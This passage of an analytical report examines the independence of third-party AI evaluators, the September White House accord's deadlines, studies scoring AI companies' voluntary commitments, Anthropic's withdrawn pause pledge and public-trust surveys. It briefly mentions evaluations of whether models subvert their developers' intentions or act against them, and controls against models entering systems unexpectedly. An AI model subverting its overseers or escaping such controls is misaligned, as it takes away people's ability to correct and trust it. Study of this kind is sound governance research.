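Apollo's agreement has two features that other evaluators could copy or avoid. It names in advance the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
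- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If Apollo's reports cover only three of these, readers will know to ask about the fourth.

The other, more troubling feature is that Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours. But if an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test and left no record, OpenAI can decline to attest. Apollo can then say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

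Employees also have to feel safe speaking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the dismissals may say less in interviews, and evaluators can't easily tell what they have chosen not to mention.

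Google and Meta have also let METR assess them, though in a one-off pilot rather than through a team inside the company. The pilot ran in February and March 2026, included Anthropic and OpenAI, and assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

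### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September calls on Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks found, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

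Reuters reported that officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

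Outsiders can check some of this if the companies name their auditors and announce the committee's meeting. But the deadlines are in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor with nothing to check in January might be asked to help write the standards, and would later be judging its own work. The board committee may also be reviewing compliance with standards that are only a few days old.

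The accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. OpenAI already presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling the accord, according to thezvi. A developer that paid a consulting firm for a two-week review of a few documents might be able to claim that it had fulfilled the accord too.

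Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring it business. Anyone can check her description of the gap by reading the accord to see whether it defines independence, but her proposed remedies need more scrutiny. Disclosing commercial relationships, methods and the limits of each assessment would help readers no matter who did the work. Accreditation could help too, but if the requirements resembled those for financial or cybersecurity audits, they might favour established firms over small groups of researchers who are better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

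### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported much more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. Some arrangements at AI developers have changed who pays the evaluator, but most still let the developer choose the evaluator. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

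METR refuses fees, which removes the most obvious pressure on it. It still needs access, which only developers can provide, and it would have little to offer its donors if developers stopped inviting it. Working with several companies makes it less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Featured Research* names OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic among those that have given it access and tokens. But donations may not pay for enough evaluators to cover every leading developer all year, particularly when developers can hire the same experts for far more money.

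Paid firms can grow faster, but a developer may be able to threaten more of their income than the audit fee. Suppose a consulting firm earns $5 million a year from evaluating a developer and $50 million from its other business with the same company. Paying for the evaluations from a common fund would protect only one eleventh of that income. The open letter's rule against other significant business would do more for such a firm's independence than changing who pays for the audit.

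An overseer could also take over the choice of evaluator, for example by drawing each developer's evaluator at random from a qualified list. Developers would have a serious objection, because they already worry, according to CNA, that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. With so few qualified groups, a random draw would often send them people who had just been working at a competitor. This worry has not stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from choosing the same evaluator, since both now have agreements with METR. An overseer could meet the objection by letting each developer reject one name before the draw. The developer could then avoid the evaluator it trusted least with its secrets, but could not reward a favourable report with another contract.

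## Do promises predict conduct, and does the public respond?

Few people see an evaluator's full report, but anyone can compare what a developer promised with what it later published. Researchers have scored AI companies this way on the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The scores bear on three claims, each of which could be true without the others. Companies that make promises may behave better than companies that don't. Making a promise may change how a company behaves. And the public may trust a company more after seeing it keep its word.

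### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

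The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92 per cent, but many earned those marks only because they made no audio or images to watermark. Without the four watermarking questions, the overall average is about 47 per cent.

A "no" means the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still have done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where a careful company has good reason to disclose little. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which counts as 0 in the first figure and 100 in the second.

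The scoring can also be lenient. Meta received a "yes" on protecting children for its work with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early indicated a company's type, and the promise itself may not have changed how the company behaved.

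Selection of this kind can produce a large gap between signers and non-signers. Suppose half of all developers are careful and follow 80 per cent of good practices, the other half are careless and follow 40 per cent, and signing changes neither figure. If 90 per cent of the careful developers and 30 per cent of the careless ones sign, signers will follow 70 per cent of good practices on average and non-signers 45 per cent. The study can't show whether such a gap exists among AI companies, because all 16 had signed.

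### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. By the deadline, most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise, according to The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 still had no framework in late 2025.

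The other 12 frameworks vary greatly in what they promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard was demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The researchers disclose that they work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the third-placed company, G42, write its framework.

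These scores measure how strong promises are. Anyone counting kept promises also needs to know this, because weak promises are easy to keep. A company that promises two easy tests and runs both has kept all its promises, while a company that promises ten demanding tests and runs seven has kept 70 per cent.

The law can make this worse. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. The EU's code of practice avoids part of the problem by specifying what a framework must cover.

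### What the indices add

Broader indices also depend mainly on what companies disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful.

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
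|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | 0.33 |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures, which is some evidence that the scores reflect something lasting about the companies. That may be their care about safety or their tendency to write more documents. The index also gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and for answering the institute's own survey, so it can't be an independent test of whether companies that sign behave better.

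A different company leads on transparency. According to Stanford University (2025), IBM came first of 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. But it scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments and, although it signed at Seoul, is not among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, came in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to be highly transparent.

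The average score on that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025, which may account for some of the fall. The figures therefore can't show how much less companies disclosed.

### Whether the promise made the difference

To find out whether a promise changes conduct, researchers would need to know what the same companies would have done without it. The nearest thing to a comparison is the Future of Life Institute's sample of nine companies. Seven signed at Seoul, and five of those have published a framework, while neither of the other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, has. But if signing made no difference and four of the nine were always going to publish nothing, there would still be a one in six chance that both non-signers were among those four. Both are also Chinese companies, which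 face different rules at home.

Timing could help show whether the promise had an effect, since a burst of new frameworks just before the deadline would be hard to explain without it. Some frameworks can't be a result of the promise because they came before it, such as Anthropic's, which was published eight months before the summit. Companies that published or revised theirs later were also preparing for laws in Europe and the United States that refer to such frameworks.

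xAI's record shows that a company can make a specific promise and still not keep it. Its framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits, as Stelling and colleagues report. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

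xAI could fairly answer that a draft binds nobody. It would be harder to defend the missing model card, because customers were already using the model and could not see the results xAI had promised to share. To learn whether xAI had skipped the tests, disliked the results or simply not finished writing, an outsider would need the dated test records.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

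Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the protections each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews of those reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its rivals.

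Anthropic gave two reasons for narrowing its safety pledge, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for, and if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Critics replied that the change would weaken other companies' promises too. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, and the institute asked Anthropic to restore its pledge. But Anthropic's score on the institute's index barely changed, from 2.64 in the 2025 edition to 2.66 a year later, so a reader who looked only at the scores would not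 have noticed the retreat.

Anthropic's argument is sound if a pause by one company would not slow the others. Developers in the assurance game give the same reason for not pausing alone. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is most valuable to outsiders when the company would lose a lot by pausing. If a company can rewrite its promise at that point, only the embarrassment of rewriting it keeps the company to it.

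Someone who checks a company's conduct only against its current policy will never count a withdrawn promise as broken. Anthropic's changelog helps because it lists every version of the company's policy with its date. There were nine versions by July 2026, five of them from that year. Outsiders should keep the old texts and count withdrawals separately from violations.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed pretraining, regardless of what its rivals did. If the delay was genuine, the company did more for safety than a reader of its new, weaker policy would have predicted.

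### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of these statements were heavily conditional. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

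An outsider learns almost nothing from a conditional pledge until the condition is met. Suppose a developer pledges to pause if every rival agrees to pause, and that once they agree, a careful developer would keep its word 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent. An outsider who initially thinks the two types equally likely should become 82 per cent confident that the developer is careful after seeing it pause. If the rivals never agree, neither type has to do anything, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 50 per cent however long the pledge goes unbroken.

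Making the pledge isn't much of a signal either. Suppose a careless developer would lose 10 by pausing and gain trust worth 4 by making the pledge. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rivals will agree, its expected loss is only 0.5, so it will make the pledge even if it means to keep it. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, its expected loss is 5 and it won't make the pledge. A conditional pledge can therefore distinguish careful developers from careless ones only when the condition is fairly likely to be met.

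A careful developer may have an honest reason to make its pledge conditional, since pausing alone might achieve nothing. It could make the pledge more convincing by taking steps now that don't depend on its rivals, such as paying for the technology to verify a pause or letting an inspector count its chips. It could also say publicly what evidence would persuade it that the others had stopped.

Some safety frameworks contain the opposite kind of condition, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without similar ones. This condition is much more likely to be met. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to their competitors could weaken standards together. If two developers take turns releasing models and each allows 10 per cent more risk than the other's last model posed, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

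### What surveys can tell us about trust

The largest recent survey experiment tested which rules people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They first asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" On average, respondents in all seven countries clearly agreed.

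People then chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first. Government authority had an advantage of only about 3 points over self-regulation by companies. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

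The small gap between governments and companies suggests that the public doesn't reject self-regulation outright. But the experiment doesn't measure whether people expect companies to keep their promises when nobody is watching. People may want a law even if they think a company is honest, just as they may want inspections of restaurants they like. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's trust in technology companies and their support for regulating AI.

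Surveys that ask about trust may not measure whether people expect overseers to keep their promises. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in government by averaging answers to three questions about its competence to manage and regulate AI. Someone could think a regulator is competent and still doubt that it will carry out the inspections it has promised.

The evidence on audits is more encouraging but less direct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both companies' own assessments and direct government testing. It also cites research from several other industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. A visible audit could therefore plausibly raise trust in an AI developer, but this evidence doesn't show that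 the extra trust would be deserved. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported falsely that a plant complied.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could describe the same developer to 1,500 people, telling a random third that it checks itself, a third that a regulator checks it and a third that an independent auditor does, and then ask how likely the developer is to run the tests it has promised. With 500 people in each group, a 10-point difference in the share who expect it to keep its promise would be too large to attribute to chance. The researchers should also vary who pays the auditor and what the auditor found. If people trusted any audited developer regardless of the result, developers would have a strong incentive to buy the least demanding audit.
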